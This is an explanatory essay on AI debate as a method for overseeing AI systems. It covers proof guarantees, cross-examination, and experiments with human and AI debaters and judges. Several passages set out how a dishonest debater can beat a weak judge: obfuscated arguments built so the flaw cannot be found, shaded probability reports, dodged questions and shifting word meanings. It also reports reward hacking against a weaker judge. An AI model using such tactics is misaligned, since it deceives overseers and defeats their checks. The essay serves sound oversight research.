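# When Honest Debaters Win: The Conditions Behind AI Debate Protocols

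## What does it mean for the honest debater to win?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides who wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using the verdict as a training reward. They hoped that the honest debater would usually win, so that training systems to win would also train them to be honest.

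Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice proposes and defends an answer, and Bob challenges it. Either may be dishonest, since Alice can defend a wrong answer and Bob can attack a right one. The rules of the debate, called the protocol, set who speaks when, what each side may say and how the ruling determines each debater's reward. Most protocols are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

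### Why a developer would train on the outcome

Training a model by reinforcement learning requires a score for each output. Many tasks have no answer key, so the score has to come from a person or another model, and the model in training tends to find outputs that this judge scores too highly, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed it on mathematics problems, using an answer key held back from training to measure accuracy. When they trained a Gemini model alone against a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They then added a second debater, Bob, to convince the same judge that Alice's solution was wrong. When they capped the length of Bob's critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the debaters split the reward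 in proportion to the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that submits a large change to a program. Bob objects that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function, and Bob disputes a single call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

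### The 99 studies

Suppose that 99 published studies have tested a drug, and the question is whether most of them show that it works. Alice answers yes and lists 66 studies that she claims show it works. The judge has time to read one or two studies. Bob picks one study from Alice's list and the judge reads it. If the study does not show what Alice claims, she loses; otherwise she wins.

The drug example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds the 99 papers and the key arithmetic. A majority of 99 is 50, so if Alice's answer is wrong, at most 49 papers support the drug, and at least 17 of the 66 on her list are false entries. Even if Bob has no idea which entries are false, picking one at random finds a false entry with probability at least 17/66, slightly better than one in four. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single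 false entry could have overturned her majority, and a random pick would find it one time in 50.

### Completeness and soundness

A protocol needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest Alice defending a correct answer wins against any Bob. Soundness means that an honest Bob defeats an Alice who defends a wrong answer, or at least holds down her reward. Neither is much use alone, since a judge who always ruled for Alice would give perfect completeness and no soundness.

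Completeness is easy to achieve in the drug debate because, if all 66 entries are true, the judge will confirm whichever one Bob picks. Soundness is harder because it depends on whether Bob can find a false entry.

Both guarantees concern the verdict and the reward. They don't ensure that the debate is safe, because they leave Alice much freedom in what she tells the judge. With 66 true studies to choose from, she could keep steering the judge towards those that make a particular manufacturer look good. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied this problem in a protocol where Alice reports probabilities. They found that she can shade each report slightly without hurting her chances of winning, and that the amount of information she slips to the judge this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

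### How strong is the guarantee?

The strongest guarantee is that the honest side always wins. In the drug debate, Bob always wins if he can tell which entries are false, because he can point to one. If he cannot tell, he wins with a stated probability. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define the general case with two probability bounds. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability at least c and a wrong one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The honest side always wins when c = 1 and s = 0.

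A single debate with blind picking does not meet this standard. An honest Alice always wins, so c = 1, but a lying Alice survives with probability up to 49/66, or about 0.74. Repeating the debate fixes this. If Alice loses as soon as any debate exposes a false entry, a lying Alice's chance of surviving drops to about 0.41 after three debates and 0.05 after ten. Ten debates require ten readings, which is more than the one or two the judge had hoped for but still far fewer than 66.

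A weaker guarantee is that honesty earns a higher average reward. Suppose Alice earns one point whenever the judge confirms the study that Bob picked. An honest Alice earns 1 point per debate on average, and a lying one at most 0.74. A liar can still win almost three debates out of four, so a single win is weak evidence of honesty. But training for higher average reward will push towards honesty. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has this form. How well it works in practice depends on the size of the gap between the averages. With a list of 50 studies, the averages could be 1 and 0.98, and a developer would have to run many debates before training picked up the difference.

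A guarantee can also be worst-case, meaning it holds for every question, or average-case, meaning it holds on average over a set of questions. Suppose a protocol that judges a thousand drugs is "95 percent reliable". If the guarantee is worst-case, Bob has at least a 95 percent chance of exposing a false claim about any given drug, and repeating the debate improves his odds. If it is average-case, the protocol may fail on 50 of the drugs every time, no matter how often the debate is repeated.

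Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize this distinction. They measure a debate's error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and ask whether best play keeps the error within a bound in every possible state of the world or only on average. They also show that guaranteeing the truth in the worst case can take many turns. In their toy model, the debaters take turns revealing facts, and the judge can verify one fact per debate. Best play always yields the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because either side can then reveal all of them. For the drug question, that would mean 99 turns each.

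Whether an average-case guarantee is good enough depends on what the system will do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on an average-case guarantee, so its argument is restricted to settings where a few bad answers can do only a little damage. Such a guarantee would be a poor basis for trusting a system if a single bad answer could be catastrophic.

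The third difference is how much the honest player has to know about the opponent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dominance is a stricter condition, because a dominant strategy must be best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for Alice when the drug works, since she wins against every Bob. Li and colleagues describe honest play as dominant for Bob too, which slightly overstates the case. If Alice always misreported the oldest studies, Bob would do better to go straight to those. Picking blindly gives him at least a 17/66 chance against every lying Alice, and repetition makes his victory nearly certain.

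In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays the best response to it. A Bob who has noticed that this Alice misreports small trials can do very well by always picking the smallest study on her list, but if she starts misreporting old trials instead, he has to learn again. A Stackelberg guarantee means that for every dishonest Alice there is some Bob who beats her, which is weaker than having one Bob who beats them all. Prover-estimator debate has this type of guarantee, with Alice committing first. Its designers construct Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which they can do only once she has settled on a strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant, although they report no training runs.

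### Computing time and the oracle

Theorists measure effort by how fast it grows with the size of the problem, n. Reading all 99 studies takes 99 readings, and twice as many studies would take twice as many readings. The notation for this is O(n), meaning at most some fixed multiple of n. If each reading takes three hours, the total is 297 hours, but the growth is still O(n). Comparing every study with every other takes 4,851 comparisons, which is O(n²). Effort that grows like n, n² or any other fixed power of n is polynomial, and theorists treat it as feasible. Going through every possible combination of sound and flawed studies would mean checking 2⁹⁹ combinations, roughly a 6 followed by 29 zeros, and each additional study would double the number. This growth is exponential, and it soon exceeds what any computer can handle.

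O(log n) is at the other end. It grows about as fast as the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is about seven for 99 studies and about 20 when n is a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that the judge's work can be this small. For example, suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation with a million elementary steps. Bob names one step he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's one-bit result for that step and its two one-bit inputs, 23 bits in all. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

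The theorems also represent the judge's opinions with an oracle, a box that answers any question in a single step and whose workings nobody can inspect. In the drug debate, "Does study 41 show that the drug works?" is one question to the oracle. Theorists chose this model because nobody can write human judgment down as a program. Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful, untrusted machine, but their methods rely on an exact description of the computation, and the main theorems behind these methods fail when the computation can consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this failure led researchers to add a second debater.

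The debaters can also put questions to the oracle. In practice, they predict what a person would answer from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up human time. Some versions make the oracle random, because two careful readers of the same study may disagree.

In this model, a "correct" answer is whatever follows from the oracle's replies. If human readers consistently misread a certain kind of badly designed trial, the misreading counts as the truth in the theorems. Buhl and colleagues therefore list good human input, which no protocol supplies, as a separate assumption.

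### Five conditions

Whether honesty wins, in any of these senses, depends on five conditions.

1. The judge must be accurate on the small claims that reach it, and calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent, brought no gain. For weaker AI judges the results of debate were mixed.

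2. Neither debater can be so much stronger than the other that skill decides the outcome. Chen and colleagues object that debate presupposes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that real systems may not oblige.

3. The question must split into subclaims that the judge can rule on and that the honest debater can answer. A count of studies splits easily, but an overall impression of a research field may not.

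4. The conclusion must be stable, in the sense that small errors in the subclaims do not overturn it. Alice's majority survives 16 false entries in a list of 66 and none in a list of 50.

5. Honest play must not need vastly more computing power than dishonest play. If Alice can plant a false entry in a minute and Bob needs a century to find it, he can know that she is lying and still lose.

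## What did the first guarantees assume?

Irving and colleagues built their proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treated this as an empirical claim, which might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. They also proved that the honest debater wins in an idealized setting, where both debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a computer program that never makes a mistake. Later theorists kept this setting while widening the range of questions that debate can settle and reducing the amount the judge has to read.

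### How a second debater helps the judge

Without help, a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle only the class of questions called P. If Alice may supply evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. For instance, the judge may have no quick way to find the factors of a very long number, but it can easily check two factors that Alice supplies by multiplying them.

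A reply from Bob helps the judge further. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better, and comparing Alaska with every other destination would take too long. But if a better place exists, Bob can name it, and the judge then only has to compare the two. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best destination at the start.

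More turns let the debaters bring in facts that the judge doesn't know. For example, Bob proposes a trip to Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change its mind after each statement, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the ruling, even if the judge feels sure before then.

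If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is large because a computer can reuse its memory. For example, a program can count the primes in an enormous range by testing one number at a time, remembering only the current number and a running total.

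Theorists knew of this link long before anyone proposed debate as a way to train AI. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits it to a 1976 paper by Chandra and Stockmeyer.

### Why the theorem holds

*AI safety via debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge. The guarantee is worst-case, so the honest side wins every time.

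The proof works by repeatedly halving the dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a program with 100 bits of memory ends by printing "yes". Its memory can be in only 2¹⁰⁰ states, so the program either finishes within 2¹⁰⁰ steps or loops forever. That limit is about 10³⁰ steps, far too many for the judge to follow.

Alice therefore states what the memory contains halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, either the program doesn't get from its starting state to her halfway state, or it doesn't get from there to her final state. Bob picks a half where her account is wrong, Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way. After 100 choices, only one step of the program is left in dispute, and the judge runs that step. Alice sends 100 memory states of 100 bits each and Bob sends 100 one-bit choices, so the debate takes about 10,100 bits.

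If Alice's answer is right, she can report the true state every time, and Bob will never reach a false step. If her answer is wrong, Bob can always choose a false half. The judge follows only one line of argument, the one Bob chose as the weakest.

Under these rules, debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out which side wins by going through every possible debate in turn. This takes little more memory than a single debate needs.

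### Seven primes below 16

Irving and colleagues also apply the method to counting primes. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her claim into one for each half of the range. She says there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob picks the false claim, and Alice has to split that one too.

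| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's next two subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | none: the judge checks 15 |

At each split, the judge adds Alice's two numbers to check that they match the count she is defending. After four splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so she loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but at least one of her two counts had to be false at each split, because two true counts cannot add up to a false total.

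This is a recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim, choose one part and repeat until the judge can decide. It has a width of two (the number of subclaims at each split) and a depth of four (the number of successive splits). Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would require a depth of 100, but the judge would still test only one number.

The example works only because Bob can tell which half is false. If he picks the lower half at the first split, Alice can defend her count of four truthfully to the end and win with a wrong answer. In the drug debate, Bob could pick blindly and still catch a lie about one time in four. Against this Alice, if he picked blindly, he would have to guess right at all four splits, which happens one time in 16. If the single false entry were 100 splits down, his chance would be one in 2¹⁰⁰.

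To know which half is false, Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains, which is much the same problem he started with. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite, from 1987, takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps to count the primes of up to n bits. For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

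The judge's last check also has to be right, whichever claim a dishonest debater steers the debate to. If the judge believes that 15 is prime, Alice can defend her count of seven and win, and Bob can't stop her. High average accuracy is not enough, because Alice chooses where to put the false prime. Even if the judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers, she can put it at the one the judge gets wrong.

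The computation must also be deterministic, meaning that the same starting point always leads to the same result. Primes satisfy this condition, but a simulation with random steps does not. Suppose the debaters disagree about a typical result of 100 coin tosses, and Alice reports 100 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false step, even though the chance of 100 heads is about one in 10³⁰.

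Irving and colleagues recognized this gap. One way to close it is to fix all the random numbers in advance and include them in the question. The theorem then applies again, but the researchers doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes early in the simulation have large effects later.

### Questioning separate copies

Alice's subclaims must also be precise. Suppose she reaches seven by saying that there are five primes between 0 and 11 and two between 11 and 15. If "between" includes both ends, each count is true, but she has counted 11 twice. Whichever count Bob attacks, she can defend it by saying that 11 belongs in that range and not the other.

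In such a short debate, Bob can ask Alice what she means, but a long argument may contain more unclear terms than the debaters have room to define. The same difficulty arises in the halving proof if the program's memory is too large for Alice to write down. She can then describe only part of the halfway state and fill in the rest later in whatever way suits her.

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020. It lets Bob question separate copies of Alice that cannot see each other's answers. He asks one copy whether the lower range includes 11 and another whether the upper range does. Neither copy knows which count he plans to attack. If both say yes, Bob can show the judge that Alice counted 11 twice. If only one says yes, Bob knows that the count for the other range is false and can attack it.

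A dishonest Alice could try to avoid detection by having her copies answer at random. Bob would then ask ten copies the same question. If each is equally likely to say yes or no, all ten agree only one time in 512, and any disagreement shows the judge that she has no settled position. An honest Alice doesn't face this problem, because her copies can all report the same facts.

Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that a developer can run several copies of a model, or rerun one model with the earlier messages removed. People are harder to question this way because nobody can erase their memory of what was said earlier.

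The method also lets debaters argue about a proof that is too long for anyone to write down. Suppose Alice claims a valid proof exists with 2¹⁰⁰ lines, and Bob names a line that he says doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The judge asks one copy of Alice for that line and other copies for the few lines it depends on. Each copy sees only its own question, so Alice can't adjust one line to fit another and has to answer as if she had fixed the whole proof in advance. If no valid proof exists, any proof she fixes will have a bad line.

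This extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes PSPACE. But Bob now has to find one bad line among 2¹⁰⁰, so the result depends heavily on his unlimited computing power.

*AI safety via debate* gives a rough idea of how much a liar gains from being able to change its story. In one experiment, two programs looked at a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. One program was honest, and the other tried to make the judge pick a wrong digit. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won 74.4 percent of the time when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. When the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time, even though the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for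 each picture and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

For comparison, the judge recognized 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels. The liar in this game had to commit to only one digit, but cross-examination has to commit a debater to a whole argument, so the gain could be quite different for debates in ordinary language.

### How little the judge has to read

The halving debate took about 10,100 bits, and so far the judge has been free to read all of them. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how many bits the judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to rule correctly, counting bits of both the question and the debate.

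The first guarantees started with circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and produce one. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits.

For a circuit with 1,024 gates, this comes to 13 bits. As in the earlier million-step example, Alice lists every result and Bob names one that he says is wrong. Say he names gate 700, an AND gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice's list gives its inputs as 1 and 0 and its output as 1. The output doesn't follow from the inputs, so Bob wins. If every output on Alice's list followed from its gate's inputs, her final answer would be right, so a wrong answer always leaves Bob a gate to name.

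Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit, and a circuit with about a billion gates needs 33.

The same trick works for any debate with a polynomial-time judge. The debaters first hold their ordinary debate. Alice then writes out each step of the computation the judge would use to rule on it, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the question is 1,000 bits long and the full ruling takes 1,000³ gates, the judge reads about 33 bits.

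In general, the judge needs O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE. The problems that a judge can settle with O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length.

There is little room to improve on this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must be able to look at any of those bits, and a judge that reads fewer than log(n) bits has too few possible paths to reach them all. For a million-bit question, the minimum is 20 bits.

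An older result seems to beat this limit. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proved that a judge who tosses coins to decide where to look can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The paper compares this judge to a busy voter who hears a few random sound bites. However, that number doesn't include the question, which the judge may read in full. The judge also sometimes accepts a wrong answer, although checking the same debate again with new coin tosses makes this less likely.

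The 2026 result reduces the judge's work but doesn't relax any condition on the debaters. In the circuit example, Bob could find the bad gate by checking all 1,024, which takes little computing power. But for a general problem in PSPACE, the debaters still have to play the original debate well before they can argue about the ruling, and in the proof they have unlimited computing power to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited.

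The result also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and follows a procedure both debaters fully know. Alice couldn't write out the steps of the ruling without knowing that procedure, so she couldn't do it for a human judge. The paper lists judges whose workings the debaters can't use, including large language models, as another open problem.

### What these results take for granted

1. Both debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited power, a dishonest Alice may be able to use an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know to be flawed although neither can find the flaw.

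2. The debaters are equally strong, which follows automatically when both are all-powerful. For real systems, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model against a copy of itself, since an Alice who is much stronger than Bob may tell lies that he can't refute.

3. The judge is right about every small claim that could reach it. For the 2026 result, it must also follow a known procedure.

4. The question splits into precise subclaims, and the judge can check that they add up to the original claim. Addition makes this easy for primes, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate would work when the judge has to combine different kinds of evidence in a more complicated way.

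5. Chance plays no part in the computation under debate.

6. Both debaters play optimally. The theorems identify the winner under best play, but they don't show that training will produce debaters who play that way.

7. In cross-examination, the copies of a debater cannot pass messages to one another. If they could, Alice could once again fit each answer to the questions that Bob had already asked.

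## What if a question does not split into parts the debaters can answer?

The guarantees so far assume that Bob can find a false subclaim however much computing it takes. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described obfuscated arguments, which are so large that neither debater can find the flaw, although both know there is one. Barnes and Christiano had run into the problem in debates between people about physics, and they had no fix for it.

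### A number that is hard to factor

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring challenge. It is composite (not prime) because it is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice says it is prime.

Bob can quickly tell that she is wrong, because fast tests check for a property that all primes share. For any odd prime p, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. With 13, for example, 2¹² is 4,096, which leaves 1. With 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves 4. This shows that 15 is composite without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and works well on numbers as large as RSA-2048. Finding the factors is much harder. No known method for ordinary computers does it in polynomial time, and the RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty.

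Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Alice can take advantage of this. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors between 2 and 2¹⁰²⁴. She divides this range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor, which is true of nine. Bob picks an interval, she divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until the judge can check a single number. She can choose the intervals so that each seems equally likely to contain the factor, and Bob has to guess. If he could reliably pick the right interval, he could factor the number.

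### The odds of a lucky guess

Suppose Alice splits each false claim into q subclaims, exactly one of which is false. As in the prime-counting debate, if Bob picks at random, he has to guess right at every split, so his chance of finding the flaw after d splits is 1/q^d.

| Subclaims per split (q) | Splits (d) | Bob's chance | Bob's expected wins in 100,000 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
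| 10 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 308 | 1 in 10³⁰⁸ | effectively none |

The last row is roughly what RSA-2048 requires, because 2¹⁰²⁴ is about 10³⁰⁸.

Repeating the debate doesn't help much either. In the drug debate, ten repetitions cut a lying Alice's chance of going uncaught to about 5 percent, but with ten subclaims at each of six splits, they would catch her only about one time in 100,000.

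A win this rare is a poor training signal. With six splits, a developer would need to run about a million debates to see one in which Bob catches the lie. If an honest Alice earns 1 point per debate, a lying one earns 0.999999 on average. Even a very good judge would make too many errors for this difference to be noticeable. If the judge wrongly rejects one true final claim in 1,000, an honest Alice loses about 100 of 100,000 debates, give or take ten by chance. Lying adds an average of only 0.1 losses to that total. Bob also learns little from a lucky win, since the location of one number's factor won't help him with the next number.

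The debaters could avoid guessing by writing out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate. But the argument has about q^d parts, and Li and colleagues consider writing them all out infeasible in most cases.

### Why the judge can't take Bob's word for it

Bob could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a correct argument.

Suppose Alice now argues, correctly, that RSA-2048 is composite. She reports the result of the fast test. To prove that the test is reliable, she claims that a lemma is true and that it implies the test never mistakes a prime for a composite. Bob replies that one of these claims must be wrong, although he can't say which. If the judge accepts this reply, correct arguments lose and the protocol is no longer complete. Requiring Bob to point to the flaw would let obfuscated arguments win, so the protocol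 would no longer be sound.

The judge would need a huge number of spot checks to tell Alice's honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step the judge checks in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that finding factors is hard, so his failure to find one is little evidence that none exists. He could add that a proof about the fast test is much easier to check, so failing to find a mistake in it is good evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest debater can't explain this difference to the judge, or doesn't know which kind of argument it is facing, much as mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

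### The physics debates

The experiments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that researchers and hired contractors played the debaters, standing in for capable AI systems. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge was not an expert.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes, because it was looking for a clear advantage for honesty, not a small statistical edge.

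The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. When asked whether an iceberg's varying density would change the answer, one asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. The team kept changing the rules to prevent such tactics, but none of the changes stopped obfuscated arguments.

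| Dishonest tactic | New rule | Why obfuscated arguments still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Each round has a short list of claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim | The honest debater doesn't know which claim to dispute |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer | The claims do support the answer, but one is false |
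| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination | The dishonest debater's copies can all give the same answers |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next claim costs a little of the debater's score | Paying doesn't show where the flaw is |
| Overstating probabilities | The score rewards accurate probabilities | A very rare flaw barely changes the average score |

A logarithmic scoring rule can make honesty the better strategy, but only if the debates reach false claims often enough. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98 percent of the time. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the judge prefers whoever put more probability on what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points relative to the honest one in each of those 98 cases but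 loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so honesty comes out ahead. With a single flaw among a million claims, the debates would almost never reach it often enough for those losses to add up.

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The pressure therefore seemed higher in one pipe, which should make its water squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake. A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but the team wanted the ruling to depend on one small claim because it doubted that judges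 could weigh two large arguments in fields they didn't understand.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process for each new claim. Over many repetitions, it collects enough false but plausible claims to support almost anything.

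Formal logic gives an exact version. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. So if A is false, only her first claim is false, and if A is true, only her second is. Bob can't tell which to attack without settling A. She can split both claims again in the same way, using new unsettled statements, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

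A judge would have trouble recognizing these arguments by their length, or by the fact that a single error can bring them down, because the honest arguments in the physics debates looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew one honest argument as a tree, which had about 30 claims when less than half of it was finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to rule for the honest side at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

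Later experiments with people were more encouraging. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates, compared with 74 percent in consultancy. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, and of the debates that judges got wrong, the researchers classed only 4 percent as confusing.

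These results are consistent with the physics debates. Both debaters could look up disputed points in the story, so the dishonest one had few places to hide a flaw. On average, they needed to show the judge only 3.5 percent of the text. The physics team was also looking for questions on which debate would fail. It hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in its arguments, so it's unclear how common the problem is. AI models may also be better than people at building such arguments.

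### Existing, finding and answering

Saying that a question "can be split up" can mean that a suitable split exists, that the honest debater can find it, or that the honest debater can answer every subclaim in it. These meanings differ for the question of whether RSA-2048 is composite, because it can be settled in several ways.

| Method | Does the split exist? | Can the debaters find it? | Can they answer every subclaim? |
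|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fast test and check each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name the two factors and multiply them | Yes | No | Yes, once they have the factors |
| Search the range interval by interval | Yes | Yes | No |

The interval search splits the question in a logically valid way. The number is prime if and only if no interval from 2 up to its square root contains a factor, and the judge can check each single number once the intervals have been divided that far. The split fails because nobody can say which intervals are free of factors.

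The requirement that a way to split the question exists is easy to satisfy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that any proof a judge could check step by step can be split by repeated halving, like the program in the PSPACE proof. Requiring that the debaters can answer every subclaim is much stronger, and they later formalize this requirement as provability.

Even if the debaters can answer every part of the honest argument, they may not be able to answer every part of the opponent's. Bob can use the fast test to show that RSA-2048 is composite, but the test doesn't help him find the flaw in Alice's interval search. Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove the need to find such flaws.

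A debater can obfuscate without relying on cryptography. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which both debaters know exactly how many numbers of a certain kind are in a large range. They can also count them exactly in short ranges, but can only estimate the count for ranges in between. Suppose Alice overstates the total by eight. She divides the excess so that her count for each half is about four too high, an error too small for Bob's rough estimates to detect. If she continues for 20 splits, about eight of the roughly one million short ranges will have a false count. Bob has about a one in 131,000 chance of reaching one of them by guessing.

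One proposal was to test whether Alice can answer the subclaims she makes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains how this might work for factoring. Bob multiplies two primes of his own, so he knows the factors, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains one of them. If she can't distinguish his number from the original and again claims there is no factor, he can prove her wrong.

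The proposal works only when Bob can make problems whose solutions he knows. He can't do this for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that he would have to solve a puzzle to make one. Alice could also answer "I don't know" to Bob's new number. To use that answer against her, he would have to show that the new problem is about as hard as the original. The researchers did not know a useful way to formalize this requirement.

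### When a model knows more than it can argue

So far, the honest debater has had some argument for its answer, but it may not always have one. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate checks, from knowledge that comes from generalizing over data. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't. She may be right 90 percent of the time and still be unable to give a layperson an argument that justifies that much confidence.

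AI models may have a lot of knowledge like this. One example, from the discussion of the 2024 post, is a model that learns to translate a language from untranslated text alone. No single sentence shows that a translation is right, because the evidence is spread across all the text. The physics team ran into a simple case with a question about how slinkies behave. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation. The team dropped questions of this kind and said it didn't expect debate to work on them.

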